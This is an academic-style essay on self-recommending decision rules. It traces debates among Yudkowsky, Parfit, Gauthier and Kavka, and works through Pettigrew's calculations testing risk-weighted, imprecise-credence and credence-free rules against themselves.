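Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, illustrates reflective inconsistency with an artificial intelligence that considers its future and rewrites its code because it would rather decide differently. Humans can't edit themselves like this, but he counts wistfully wishing for a different algorithm as the same failing. He says he knows of no formal framework for comparing abstract algorithms by expected utility, so he can demonstrate the inconsistency only in specific problems.

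The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. For an agent that can change its algorithm, keeping the present one is an option like any other, to be judged by its expected consequences.
2. With some algorithms, the agent will foresee that it would do better with a different one.
3. If the problem is fair, an agent that systematically does worse than others, and knows in advance that it will, is to that extent irrational.
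4. So an algorithm that its own user would replace in order to do better in a fair problem is not the rational one.

Yudkowsky's main target is CDT, because a CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would rewrite itself to take one box.

Yudkowsky includes the word "fair" because of a case he calls the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence offers an agent box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill her daughter unless she chooses by picking the label that comes first in the alphabet. She can't save her daughter by reasoning that she should take box A, because the superintelligence monitors her thoughts and will accept only a choice made without regard to consequences. But if she can edit her code, expected utility maximisation advises her to add an exception that makes her choose alphabetically for one hour that day. Yudkowsky doesn't count this as a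 flaw in expected utility maximisation, and says he would think less of an algorithm that refused the change.

The case is also a counterexample to step 4 of Pettigrew's contradiction, if that step is read as a general claim. Even if expected utility maximisation is the correct rule, it may be impermissible for this agent to keep using it during that hour.

Yudkowsky therefore counts a failure against an algorithm only if the problem is "decision-determined". In such a problem, what happens to an agent depends on the choices she makes, or is disposed to make, in the decisions she actually faces, and not on how she arrives at them. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor considers only whether she will take one box or two. Nozick's original version doesn't qualify, because the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if he expects her to decide by tossing a coin.

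A defender of CDT can propose a narrower standard of fairness, under which outcomes may depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky calls problems that meet this standard "action-determined" and grants that CDT agents have no reason to rewrite themselves to handle such problems. Whether reflective inconsistency in Newcomb's problem counts against CDT then depends on which standard of fairness is right, and neither side can settle that by pointing to the inconsistency.

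His own standard isn't quite right either. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine someone who makes a copy of one agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The original agent always loses, though others may win. The game seems unfair to her, yet she loses only because of what she does. Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of fairness that handles such cases.

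Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless expect the correct decision theory to "endorse its own use". Some causal decision theorists accept a theory that doesn't, and Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures endorsed by the best theory of action. Their opponents can reject this proposal about how to use the word. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a more substantial argument. Everyone can agree that it would be good news to learn that a beloved daughter follows the theory that gets people most of what they want. They find it strange to suppose that some other theory is correct, because a loving parent might then have to hide decision theory textbooks from her. Parfit thought that a correct theory could be harmful in this way.

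### Parfit's reply: a theory can advise us not to follow it

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses what he calls the Self-interest Theory, which says that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him. Parfit calls the theory "indirectly self-defeating" for a person if trying to achieve this aim makes him achieve it less well. Sometimes this happens because the person is incompetent, like a thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it and is often caught. Parfit blames the thief for that, not the theory. He is interested in people who never do anything that is worse for them and still lose out because of their disposition.

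One of his examples is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. If her good consists in happiness, working so hard is worse for her. But she could stop only by caring much less about her books, and then her work would bore her and she would be even less happy.

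In another example, a traveller's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she will take him home, where he keeps his money. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. The driver can see this and leaves him there for the night. He can't avoid this by deciding to keep his promise, because he can't decide to do what he knows he won't do.

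The Self-interest Theory implies that the traveller's disposition is the most rational one to have. It also implies that he should get rid of it if he can, because he would be better off if he were trustworthy. Parfit argues that these claims don't conflict, because calling a disposition rational is not the same as advising anyone to have it. Under the theory, the traveller's only substantive aim is that his life go well, and being rational is not part of that aim unless it makes his life go better. He is stranded because of a disposition that, according to the theory, he should lose if he can, so the theory doesn't fail in its own terms.

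Parfit's armed-robbery case, which he returns to in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), makes the separation more vivid. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. Threats are now useless against him, and he can't call the police, so the robber is less likely to kill anyone. Before the robber leaves, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It was rational to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is irrational. Both claims seem true, and a single theory can imply both.

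The robbery shows that a theory can correctly imply that somebody should stop following it. A defender of the self-recommendation test might still set the case aside, as Yudkowsky does with the Alphabetical Box. The robber responds to the drug, which he watches the man take, and the drug helps partly by leaving the man unable to call the police. The beatings and burnings add nothing to this benefit. No decision rule could provide it merely by selecting better acts.

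The desert case is harder to set aside because the driver cares only about whether the traveller will pay, which makes the problem decision-determined. A traveller whose rule selects paying, and who therefore expects to pay, gets home. Yudkowsky would count being stranded against any rule that leads to it. Parfit would say that the traveller should make himself trustworthy, but that paying once he is home would still be irrational.

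James Joyce defends CDT in a similar way in a dialogue that Yudkowsky quotes. In a version of Newcomb's problem, Rachel takes the extra $1,000, while Irene refuses it and becomes rich. Rachel admits she wishes she were more like Irene. But she says she wishes for Irene's options, meaning the chance to choose when the million is there, and doesn't approve of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky objects that Rachel wishes only to be the sort of person who refuses the $1,000, which is a wish about how she chooses and has nothing to do with Irene's genes or way of thinking. The objection distinguishes Rachel from the drugged man, who has no wish to do what the drug makes him do. It doesn't refute Joyce, who can reply that Rachel would gain from being that sort of person, not from refusing the money once the prediction has been made.

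### Criteria of rightness and decision procedures

Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right or rational, from a decision procedure, which is a way of making up one's mind. Under utilitarianism, for instance, an act is right if it produces the most welfare, but it doesn't follow that people should calculate welfare before they act. The calculations take time, and others react badly to people who reason this way, so a utilitarian may do more good by keeping promises out of habit. Philosophers call a theory self-effacing if, by its own criterion, people should be guided by something else. Few of them think this is enough to refute a moral theory.

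In a 2019 online exchange, a participant sympathetic to CDT applied this distinction to decision theory. He said that academic defenders of CDT usually mean a criterion, whereas critics who work on AI usually mean a procedure. Someone can accept CDT as the criterion and still refuse to build a machine that decides by it. He allowed that self-effacement counted somewhat against CDT but gave more weight to another principle, that it is irrational to do what will definitely make things worse. His opponents' preferred rules violate this principle because they can require an agent to leave $1,000 behind when she can see that both boxes are full. He thought that no criterion could satisfy the principle and also avoid being self-effacing, and he had only intuition to rely on in choosing which requirement to drop.

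His main opponent replied that the critics knew the distinction and were relying on it. He argued that the change CDT recommends would require the agent to abandon CDT even as her standard for choosing which rule to follow, so it is more than a shortcut for finding the acts CDT favours. The policy of never making things worse also leaves agents worse off, he said, because those known to follow it lose money to predictors. He asked why the principle should still carry any weight. Another participant suggested that there might be no single correct criterion, just as Arrow's theorem shows that no voting system has every property one would like.

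The comparison with utilitarianism fits some cases better than others. A utilitarian who keeps promises out of habit may hope that the habit usually leads her to the right acts by utilitarian standards, and does so more reliably than calculating would. Pettigrew excludes this kind of self-effacement by considering only ideal agents. The traveller in the desert, however, has to adopt a disposition to do something later that is contrary to the Self-interest Theory, and being better at calculating wouldn't change that. The self-recommendation test is meant to count this second kind of self-effacement against a theory. The distinction between criteria and procedures shows only that a self-effacing theory can be consistent, not that we should believe it.

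### Gauthier's principle

David Gauthier rejected Parfit's separation of dispositions from acts. He held that if it is rational for an agent to have a disposition, it is rational for her to act on it, even if another act would be better for her. On this view, the traveller should become trustworthy, so he should also pay.

The principle is part of a wider test of theories. MacIntosh (2013) explains that Gauthier held the correct theory of practical rationality to be the one we would do best to obey, given the aim of rationality. Followers of Hume take this aim to be satisfying one's desires. On the received theory, an act is rational only if it advances the aim. Gauthier also allowed an act that doesn't advance it, provided that forming the intention to do it leads other people to advance the aim for us. His 1984 theory was meant to cover both promises to cooperate and threats to retaliate,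 but his 1994 theory covered only promises. In *Assure and Threaten*, the 1994 paper, he credits Parfit with the idea of starting from an aim but says that he largely ignores Parfit's discussion of self-defeating theories.

Gauthier's principle would complete the argument from contradiction. Suppose a rule advises the traveller to become trustworthy but forbids him to pay once he is home. If he should become trustworthy, then by Gauthier's principle it is rational for him to pay, and the rule is wrong to forbid it. If he should not become trustworthy, the rule is wrong to advise it.

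Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with an objection that defeats an early argument of Gauthier's but not the argument from contradiction. Gauthier began from the Self-interest Theory, claimed that it would be better for us to believe his own theory instead, and concluded that his own theory was true. Kagan pointed out that the two theories are incompatible, so if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's is false. And if the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter which theory it recommends that we believe. The argument from contradiction is meant to show only that the self-undermining rule is false, not that whatever the rule recommends in its place is true.

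### The toxin puzzle

A puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983 is a good test of Gauthier's principle. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it. The money will be in your account hours before the time comes, and you are free to change your mind. If the money is worth 100 to you and the illness costs you 10, the payoffs are:

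| | Drink | Don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink at midnight | 90 | 100 |
| Don't intend to drink | −10 | 0 |

Tomorrow afternoon, not drinking will be better by 10 in either row. Kavka argued that a rational person knows this, so she knows that she won't drink, and she can't intend to do what she knows she won't do. She therefore can't reach either outcome in the top row, and she gets 0. Gauthier thought that a rational person could form the intention and, once she had, should consider only acts compatible with it. She should therefore drink, so she gets 90 and can't get 100.

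A person who accepts Gauthier's view and can act on it therefore gets 90, while Kavka's rational person gets nothing. One-boxers offer the same kind of evidence in Newcomb's problem. But by the afternoon the money is already in the bank, and drinking will bring nothing but a day of pain.

Parfit's reply to Gauthier applies here too. It may be rational to make yourself intend to drink, by hypnosis if necessary, and still be irrational to drink. Gauthier similarly claimed of nuclear deterrence that we could not intend to retaliate if we believed that retaliation would be irrational. Parfit answers that, if so, it might be in our interests to come to believe that retaliation would be rational. That would give us a practical reason to have the belief, but no evidence that it is true. He also wonders how we could persuade ourselves of something when our only ground for believing it is that the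 belief would be useful.

### Bombs, coconuts and temporary dispositions

Parfit's main counterexample to Gauthier's principle is set on a desert island. You have become someone who always carries out threats, and you hope to enslave me by threatening to set off a bomb. Neither of us can deceive the other. My only protection is to become someone who ignores threats, and I reasonably expect this to be best for me. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If I act on my disposition and ignore the threat, we both die.

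At first Gauthier accepted that it would be rational for me to ignore the threat. He later revised his principle, and Parfit distinguishes three versions of it:

- Version A: it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that this would make our lives go better.
- Version B: it is rational to act on a disposition if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.
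- Version C: it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better now.

Version A requires me to refuse the coconut. Version B seems not to, since your threat shows me that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake. But suppose I would have died long ago without this disposition. In that case, acquiring it did make my life go better, so Version B also requires me to refuse. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed, so if I hand over the coconut I will soon be free. It would now be irrational for me to keep the disposition if I could lose it, and he sees no sense in calling it rational to die out of loyalty to a disposition because it once saved my life.

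Version C gives the right answer about the coconut, but it no longer supports Gauthier's view of promises, because being trustworthy usually benefits us while we are negotiating an agreement and not when we have to keep it. If someone could break a promise quickly and in secret, it would be better for her to lose her trustworthiness just long enough to do so, and Version C permits this. The toxin puzzle has the same structure. By the afternoon, the intention to drink has brought in all the money it ever will, so Version C gives no reason to drink. The versions that support drinking the toxin can also require me to let myself be blown up.

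One reply in *desirable dispositions and rational actions*, a LessWrong discussion of a similar case, is that ignoring every threat is not the best disposition, because it would be better to ignore all threats except those that plainly result from an accidental lapse. This defends Gauthier's principle against the coconut case if agents can choose dispositions this specific. A similar exception does not help in the toxin case, because an intention to drink unless the money has already arrived is not an intention to drink.

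The armed robbery case raises a different problem for Gauthier's principle, which implies that the man's mad acts are rational because his temporary madness is a useful disposition. Gauthier objected that the mad acts are useful in themselves, because they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit removes this feature by having the robber see the man take the drug and know what it does. The man might now burn his manuscripts because he believes it is irrational, and his act would still be rational under Gauthier's principle. Parfit finds this hard to believe, and so will most readers.

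Anyone who defends the self-recommendation test with Gauthier's principle has to restrict the principle, most naturally to dispositions that are useful only because of the acts they would produce. This includes the trustworthy traveller's disposition but excludes the drugged man's. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on something close to this when they argue that, if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. The restricted principle no longer implies that mad acts are rational, but it still implies that the traveller should pay when nothing further depends on the payment, which Parfit denies.

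The two positions differ less in practice than they appear to. Parfit notes that the Self-interest Theory and Gauthier's theory both advise us to acquire the useful disposition if we can. They disagree about whether acting on it is rational. An agent who could rewrite herself before meeting the driver would make the same change under either theory. The theories' advice differs if she is already home, can still choose, and never made the change.

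### Why passing the test is not enough

Pettigrew uses the test only to eliminate candidate rules, not to show that a rule that passes is correct. A rule that permits every available option will recommend itself, because adopting it is one of those options. But it also permits the patient to take either medicine and a thirsty person to drink the toxin for nothing.

Reflective stability would exclude the rule that permits everything, since this rule also permits replacing it with any rival. But some absurd rules are reflectively stable. Yudkowsky observes in a footnote that a person who always takes the alphabetically first option will be consistent under reflection, because no decision theory has a name that comes before "alphabetical". Renaming a rival "aardvark theory" would change this result, which suggests that the rule's stability is weak evidence that it is correct. An agent who values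 her own way of thinking for its own sake may also keep her rule, even if it leaves her much worse off in other ways.

One can even make a failing rule pass the test by adding an instruction to choose that rule when choosing among decision rules. The amended rule has the same implications as before for medicines, bets and boxes, so it is no better as a guide to them. A defender of the test will want to disqualify it, most obviously because a rule should apply to the choice of a rule as it does to any other decision. But Parfit's traveller applies the Self-interest Theory to the choice of a disposition just as he applies it to everything else, which is why the theory implies that he should become someone who will act against it.

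## Rules for risk and imprecise belief, tested on themselves

Even absurd rules can recommend themselves, so the test is informative mainly when a rule fails it. In Pettigrew's 2023 draft, expected utility maximisation passes, as do the rules for agents who have no credences at all. The rules for agents who care about risk, and for agents whose beliefs are too vague for exact credences, mostly fail. A later paper by Pettigrew and two colleagues strengthens the result about risk and weakens the one about vague beliefs.

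### An unknown problem with two options

In the set-up Pettigrew uses most, the agent knows that she will face a single decision problem with two options and two states, but she doesn't know which problem it will be. Four numbers between 0 and 1 describe the problem, written (a, b; c, d). The first option has utility a in one state and b in the other, and the second option has utilities c and d in the same two states. On this scale, the choice between the two medicines is (0.9, 0.3; 0, 1).

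She now chooses a rule for this problem. The rule's utility is the utility of the option she ends up with, which depends on which problem comes up, which state is actual, and which option she would take if the rule permitted both. Pettigrew assumes that these three factors are independent, so learning which problem she faces gives her no evidence about the state. In most of his calculations, he also assumes that all combinations of the four numbers are equally likely.

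### Why expected utility maximisation passes

The proof needs neither the uniform spread nor the limit of two options:

1. In any given problem, the option that expected utility maximisation selects has an expected utility at least as high as the option that a rival rule selects.
2. Because the problems are independent of the states, her credences in the states are the same now as they will be when she faces the problem. So step 1 holds by her present credences.
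3. The present expected utility of a rule is an average. For each problem, she takes the expected utility of the option that the rule selects there, multiplies it by the chance of facing that problem, and adds up the results.
4. Expected utility maximisation does at least as well as its rival in every problem, so its average is at least as high.

In symbols, the value of a rule R is

Σ P(D) × [Σ P(s) × u(R(D), s)],

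where the outer sum runs over the problems D, the inner sum runs over the states s, and R(D) is the option that R selects in D. Expected utility maximisation makes the part in square brackets as large as possible for every D, so no other rule can have a larger total.

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, add that a rival does strictly worse if it has a positive chance of selecting an option with less than the highest expected utility. They also drop the assumption that problems and states are independent, provided the agent conditionalises on the problem she faces.

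The statistician I. J. Good published a forerunner of this proof in 1967. Suppose that an agent can get some evidence for free before she makes a known decision, and that she will conditionalise on it and maximise expected utility. Good proved that accepting the evidence has at least as high an expected utility as refusing it. For example, the patient with credence 0.4 in Illness 1 would take Medicine 2 without further evidence, for an expected utility of 6. If he took a free test that is right 80% of the time, whichever illness he has, he would take Medicine 1 if it indicated Illness 1 and Medicine 2 otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.32 × 9 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.48 × 10 + 0.08 × 0 = 8.04. Good's proof averages over possible pieces of evidence, as Pettigrew's averages over possible problems.

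Peter Brown used Good's result in 1976 to show that an agent expects to do at least as well by conditionalising as by responding to evidence in any other way. Mark Schervish and Ben Levinstein later compared credences under a fixed decision rule, for an agent who doesn't know which decision she will face. Suppose a bet pays 1 if it rains, and its price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who acts on a credence of q will buy the bet whenever the price is below q. An agent whose own credence is p expects a utility of pq − q²/2 from letting that person choose for her, which is highest when q = p. If p = 0.3, she expects 0.045 from using her own credence and only 0.025 from using a credence of 0.5. Pettigrew instead holds the credences fixed and compares decision rules.

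### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed risk-weighted expected utility theory in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, partly to accommodate the choices that Allais described. Expected utility theory allows a person to be cautious about money, because an extra dollar may be worth less to her when she is rich, but not about utility itself. In Buchak's theory, two agents with the same credences and utilities can value a gamble differently because of their attitudes to risk, as *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) explains.

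The theory represents this attitude by a risk function R, which turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. It is continuous and strictly increasing, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1. To value an option, the agent lists its possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ. She starts with the worst, which she is sure to get at least, and adds each further gain multiplied by the weight of the chance that she will get at least that much:

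u₁ + R(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + R(P(at least uₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p², the weights are lower than the probabilities, so possible gains above the worst outcome count for less and the agent is risk-averse. If R(p) = √p, the agent is risk-seeking.

Suppose R(p) = p², and the agent must choose between a utility of 1 for sure and an even chance of 3 or 0. She values the sure option at 1 and the gamble at 0 + 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so she takes the sure option, even though the gamble has an expected utility of 1.5.

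Now suppose she learns in advance that this choice has only a 50% chance of arising, and that otherwise she will simply get 3. If her rule takes the sure thing, she has an even chance of 1 or 3. If her rule gambles, she gets 3 with probability 0.75 and 0 with probability 0.25. By her own measure, the two rules are worth

sure thing: 1 + 0.5² × (3 − 1) = 1.5

gamble: 0 + 0.75² × (3 − 0) = 1.6875.

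She therefore prefers a rule that gambles, although she will want the sure thing if the choice arises. This can't happen to someone who maximises expected utility, because she values a rule by averaging its values in the separate problems. In Buchak's theory, the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among all the outcomes that might occur, including those in other problems. The chance of getting 3 without having to choose makes 0 unlikely overall, so the agent is more willing to risk it.

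This result depends on the example's details. If she would get 0 instead of 3 when the choice doesn't arise, taking the sure thing is worth 0.25 in advance and gambling is worth 0.1875, so she approves of her own choice. If she would get 3, she prefers the gambling rule only if the choice has less than an 80% chance of arising.

### Which attitudes to risk fail

Pettigrew wanted to know whether such failures also occur when the agent knows much less about what she will face. He gave her a credence of 0.3 in one of the two states, used the uniform spread, and considered risk functions of the form R(p) = pᵐ. For each exponent m, he calculated which other exponents she would rather use:

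| Her exponent | Attitude to risk | Exponents she ranks above her own |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Seeking | 0.5 to about 1.1 |
| 0.7 | Seeking | 0.7 to about 1.03 |
| 1 | Neutral | None |
| 1.5 | Averse | About 1.05 to 1.5 |
| 2 | Averse | About 1.2 to 2 |

An agent with an exponent of 2 would like to be somewhat less averse to risk, but she doesn't rank expected utility maximisation, which has an exponent of 1, above her present rule. The risk-seeking agents do rank it above theirs. So a rule can fail the test without recommending expected utility maximisation over itself.

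An agent who follows these preferences may change exponents several times. In an earlier blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories*, Pettigrew restricted utilities to whole numbers from 0 to 22 and gave the agent equal credence in the two states. An agent with an exponent of 2 then prefers 1.5, an agent with 1.5 prefers 1.4, and so on down to 1.1. Lewis saw the same instability in inductive methods that rate another method above themselves.

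These results are calculations for particular cases, and Pettigrew has no proof that every non-neutral risk function fails under such a spread. Pettigrew and colleagues extended the calculations to credences from 0.1 to 0.9, exponents from 0.5 to 2, and 25 spreads of utilities, some of which made high or low utilities more common. In every case except the neutral one, the agent preferred some other exponent to her own.

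But she doesn't always want to move closer to neutrality. Pettigrew also considered a case in which she will be offered a bet that pays 1, at an unknown price. For several spreads of prices, an agent with a credence of 0.3 in winning and an exponent of 2 prefers an exponent of 2.1, which would make her more cautious.

This can happen, for example, when her credence is 0.5 and prices are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If R(p) = p², she will buy the bet at any price below 0.25, so beforehand she has a 12.5% chance of buying and winning and the same chance of buying and losing. Squaring reduces the weight on winning to about 1.6% but raises the weight on losing to 1 − 0.875², or about 23%. The winnings are larger than the losses, but not by enough to compensate. She therefore values her own rule at about −0.017 and would rather refuse every bet, which is worth 0.

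According to Pettigrew's lecture *Choosing from a point of view* (2025), every risk function except the neutral one fails under an even spread of prices like this. The lecture also describes a case in which a risk-averse agent passes the test even though her rule can leave her worse off for sure. Like the bets on tomorrow's weather, each bet wins 2 or loses 1, but these are on a tennis player. The agent has R(p) = p³ and thinks the player equally likely to win or lose. She will face either a bet on a win followed by a bet on a loss, or two bets on a win, and she can't tell which sequence she is in when the first bet comes.

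She declines every bet. In the first sequence she ends up with 0, though accepting both bets would have guaranteed her 1. But a policy of accepting every bet could lose her 2 in the other sequence, and she values that policy at −0.6875 overall. She also values every other policy she could carry out at less than 0, so she approves of always declining. This supports Pettigrew's complaint that arguments from a single sequence ignore how a rule might make up for a loss elsewhere.

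### A general result from Allais's choices

For rules that permit the choices Allais described, Pettigrew and colleagues have an argument that doesn't depend on computation. A lottery has 100 tickets, and the agent chooses between two options in each of two problems:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| 1B | £0 | £5 million | £1 million |
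| 2A | £1 million | £1 million | £0 |
| 2B | £0 | £5 million | £0 |

Many people choose 1A over 1B, because 1A guarantees a million, but choose 2B over 2A. This combination violates expected utility theory, because the options in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and in the same way in both pairs.

If the draw is limited to those eleven tickets, Safe pays £1 million whichever is drawn, and Risky pays nothing on one ticket and £5 million on each of the other ten. Suppose the agent would choose Risky if she faced this choice. If she has an 11% chance of facing it and otherwise receives £1 million, a rule that selects Safe gives her the same prospects as 1A, and a rule that selects Risky gives her the same prospects as 1B. She prefers 1A, so she must prefer the rule that selects Safe. Suppose instead that she would choose Safe. If she has the same 11% chance of facing the choice but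 otherwise receives nothing, the two rules correspond to 2A and 2B. She prefers 2B, so she must prefer the rule that selects Risky. Either way, there is a situation in which she would rather have someone with a different rule choose for her.

She might also be indifferent between Safe and Risky, and then only one of the two policies open to her is impermissible. Pettigrew and colleagues deal with this by adding £1 to each of Risky's payouts in the choice itself. On the usual theories of risk, this small addition makes her prefer Risky without reversing her preference for 1A.

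The same construction works for any violation of the Independence Axiom. The axiom requires that if an agent prefers one option to another, she also prefers some chance of the first to an equal chance of the second, when she will get the same third thing otherwise. An agent who violates it can be made to choose a rule before she knows whether she will be offered the two options or receive the third thing. She will then prefer a rule that selects the option she would reject if offered both.

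### When the agent has no exact credences

Suppose the doctor can say only that the probability of Illness 1 is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.6. Some philosophers think that a patient who knows no more than this should not have an exact credence. They represent his beliefs by a set of credences, here all those from 0.3 to 0.6. By these credences, Medicine 1 has an expected utility of between 4.8 and 6.6, and Medicine 2 of between 4 and 7. The two are equally good at a credence of 0.4375, so the members of the set disagree about which medicine is better. Pettigrew examines six rules for such cases:

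| Rule | It forbids an option if | The patient may take |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | another has a higher expected utility at the middle of the range | Medicine 1 |
| Γ-Maximin | another has a higher lowest expected utility | Medicine 1 |
| Γ-Maxi | another is at least as good in its lowest and its highest expected utility, and better in one | Either |
| Global Dominance | its highest expected utility is below another's lowest | Either |
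| E-Admissibility | no credence in the set gives it the top expected utility | Either |
| Maximality | some single alternative is better by every credence in the set | Either |

In the 2023 draft, only the midpoint rule always recommends itself. It does so because following it amounts to maximising expected utility with an exact credence, 0.45 in this case. For the same reason, it is unpopular with those who favour imprecise credences.

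For each of the other rules, Pettigrew found sets of credences at which it ranks the midpoint rule above itself. Global Dominance does this, for example, if the set runs from 0.25 or less up to 1. Across the credences in such a set, the highest expected utility of using Global Dominance is lower than the lowest expected utility of using the midpoint rule. Pettigrew finds this surprising because a lenient rule seldom forbids anything, so one might expect it not to forbid itself.

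The failures also occur with three options. E-Admissibility and Maximality always agree when there are two options, but they can differ when there are three, because an option can be worse than some alternative on every credence without any one alternative being better on all of them. In a three-option case with credences from 0.3 to 0.6, Maximality ranks E-Admissibility above itself, and both rank the midpoint rule above themselves.

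The results for E-Admissibility and Maximality depend on what it means to use a rule that permits several options. In the draft, Pettigrew assumed that the agent has a fixed credence that she will take the first option whenever the rule permits both, so from her present point of view her choice is a lottery. The 2025 paper starts instead with policies that select a definite option in each problem. The test is then whether a rule forbids all the policies that its followers might carry out.

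Γ-Maximin does. The example is a case of Daniel Ellsberg's, with small changes. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent will face one of two choices, with equal probability:

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1E | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| 1F | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| 2E | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| 2F | £0 | £10 | £10 |

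If utility is linear in pounds, 1E has an expected utility of £3.33 whatever the proportion, while 1F could be worth as little as £1, so Γ-Maximin selects 1E. In the other choice it selects 2F, which is worth £6.67, over 2E, which could be worth as little as £4.33. But whichever colour comes up, the policy of taking 1E and 2F gives her an even chance of £10 or nothing, worth £5, while the policy of taking 1F and 2E gives her an even chance of £11 or £1, worth £6. The only policy that follows Γ-Maximin in both choices is therefore impermissible when Γ-Maximin is used to judge the policies in advance.

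E-Admissibility is harder to convict. Suppose the agent's set contains just two credences in some proposition X, 0.4 and 0.6. She is equally likely to face a choice between 10 for sure and a gamble that pays 20 if X is false, or between 10 for sure and a gamble that pays 20 if X is true. E-Admissibility permits either option in either choice. But the policies have these expected utilities:

| Policy | If the credence in X is 0.4 | If the credence in X is 0.6 |
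|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 10 either way | 10 | 10 |
| Gamble either way | 10 | 10 |
| Gamble only against X | 11 | 9 |
| Gamble only on X | 9 | 11 |

E-Admissibility forbids always taking the sure 10 and always gambling, since neither policy is best by either credence. It permits the other two policies. If independence holds, it permits a policy only if some single credence in the set makes that policy's choice optimal in practically every problem the agent might face. Choosing at random among the permitted options usually violates this condition, which explains the result in the draft.

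Maximality permits all four policies here, because none of them has an alternative with higher expected utility on both credences. Pettigrew and colleagues show that Maximality becomes as strict as E-Admissibility if the agent has exact credences about which problem she will face and there is no chance of a tie for the highest expected utility. Maximality might also avoid this result if her way of choosing among permitted options is imprecise, though they find it hard to see how anyone could carry out such a policy.

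In his lecture, Pettigrew calls a rule strongly self-undermining if it forbids every policy that follows it, and weakly self-undermining if it forbids some. Meacham says a rule recommends itself only if every policy that follows it is among the best, so a weakly self-undermining rule doesn't recommend itself. But the argument from contradiction applies only to strongly self-undermining rules, since an agent can follow a weakly self-undermining rule such as E-Admissibility and still keep to a policy that the rule permits.

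A defender of E-Admissibility can say that coordination between choices is valuable. This is a curious thing to value, because the agent will face only one of the problems and so must coordinate her choice with one she never makes. Coordination also requires her to behave as if she had an exact credence. Her attitudes may still differ from those of someone who has one, since she regards the options as incomparable instead of ranking them. But Pettigrew and colleagues question how much this differs from the view that an agent must have exact credences and may choose them from a range that her evidence allows.

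### When the agent has no credences at all

Maximin needs no credences, and neither does the rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in the 1950s. Hurwicz's rule scores each option by λ times its best utility plus (1 − λ) times its worst, where λ, between 0 and 1, measures optimism. The rule reduces to Maximin when λ = 0.

In Pettigrew's set-up these rules recommend themselves trivially, because they give every rule the same score, λ. The agent might face a problem in which both options yield 0 in the actual state, or one in which both yield 1, so every rule has a worst result of 0 and a best result of 1. Maximin therefore permits its own use, but it also permits the use of a rule that always selects the option with the worse worst case.

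Pettigrew considers a stricter version of Maximin that also forbids any option that does worse than another in some states and better in none. This version still passes the test, because no rival rule can do at least as well in every situation and better in some. Such a rival would have to select, in some decision problem, an option that does at least as well as the strict rule's choice in every state and better in some, and the strict rule never selects an option that another beats in this way.

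The proof that Maximin passes its own test doesn't require a wide spread of problems, but it assumes that the agent will face just one problem from some list. In each problem, Maximin selects an option whose worst case is at least as good as any other option's. So no rival can have a better worst result across the list. The bets on the weather caused trouble for Maximin because the agent faced both of them and added up the results.

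Hurwicz's rule has no such protection. With λ = 0.5, the rule gives equal weight to the best and worst outcomes, so an agent prefers an even chance of 3 or 0 to a sure 1, by 1.5 to 1. Suppose she might instead get 10 without having to choose. A rule that takes the sure thing now scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, and a rule that gambles scores 5. She therefore fails the test in this narrow case, though she passes under the wide spread, because she scores the sure-thing rule higher but would gamble if she had to choose.

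### Replies on behalf of the failing rules

Defenders of risk-weighted expected utility can say that an agent should apply her attitude to risk only once, to a whole policy, and then carry out that policy. In his lecture, Pettigrew traces this reply to several authors, including Gauthier and Buchak. The agent who has a 50% chance of facing the choice between 1 and the gamble would then decide in advance to gamble, and would gamble if she faced the choice. Her rule and her policy would not conflict, because she would no longer apply the rule to the later choice separately.

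The drawback is that her choice must depend on things she knows didn't happen. She should gamble if she would otherwise have received 3, but take the sure 1 if she would otherwise have received nothing. Her options, credences, utilities and attitude to risk are the same in both cases when she chooses. A defender may accept this, since people often think they should keep to a plan, but then an agent can't use the theory to work out what to do from her present situation alone.

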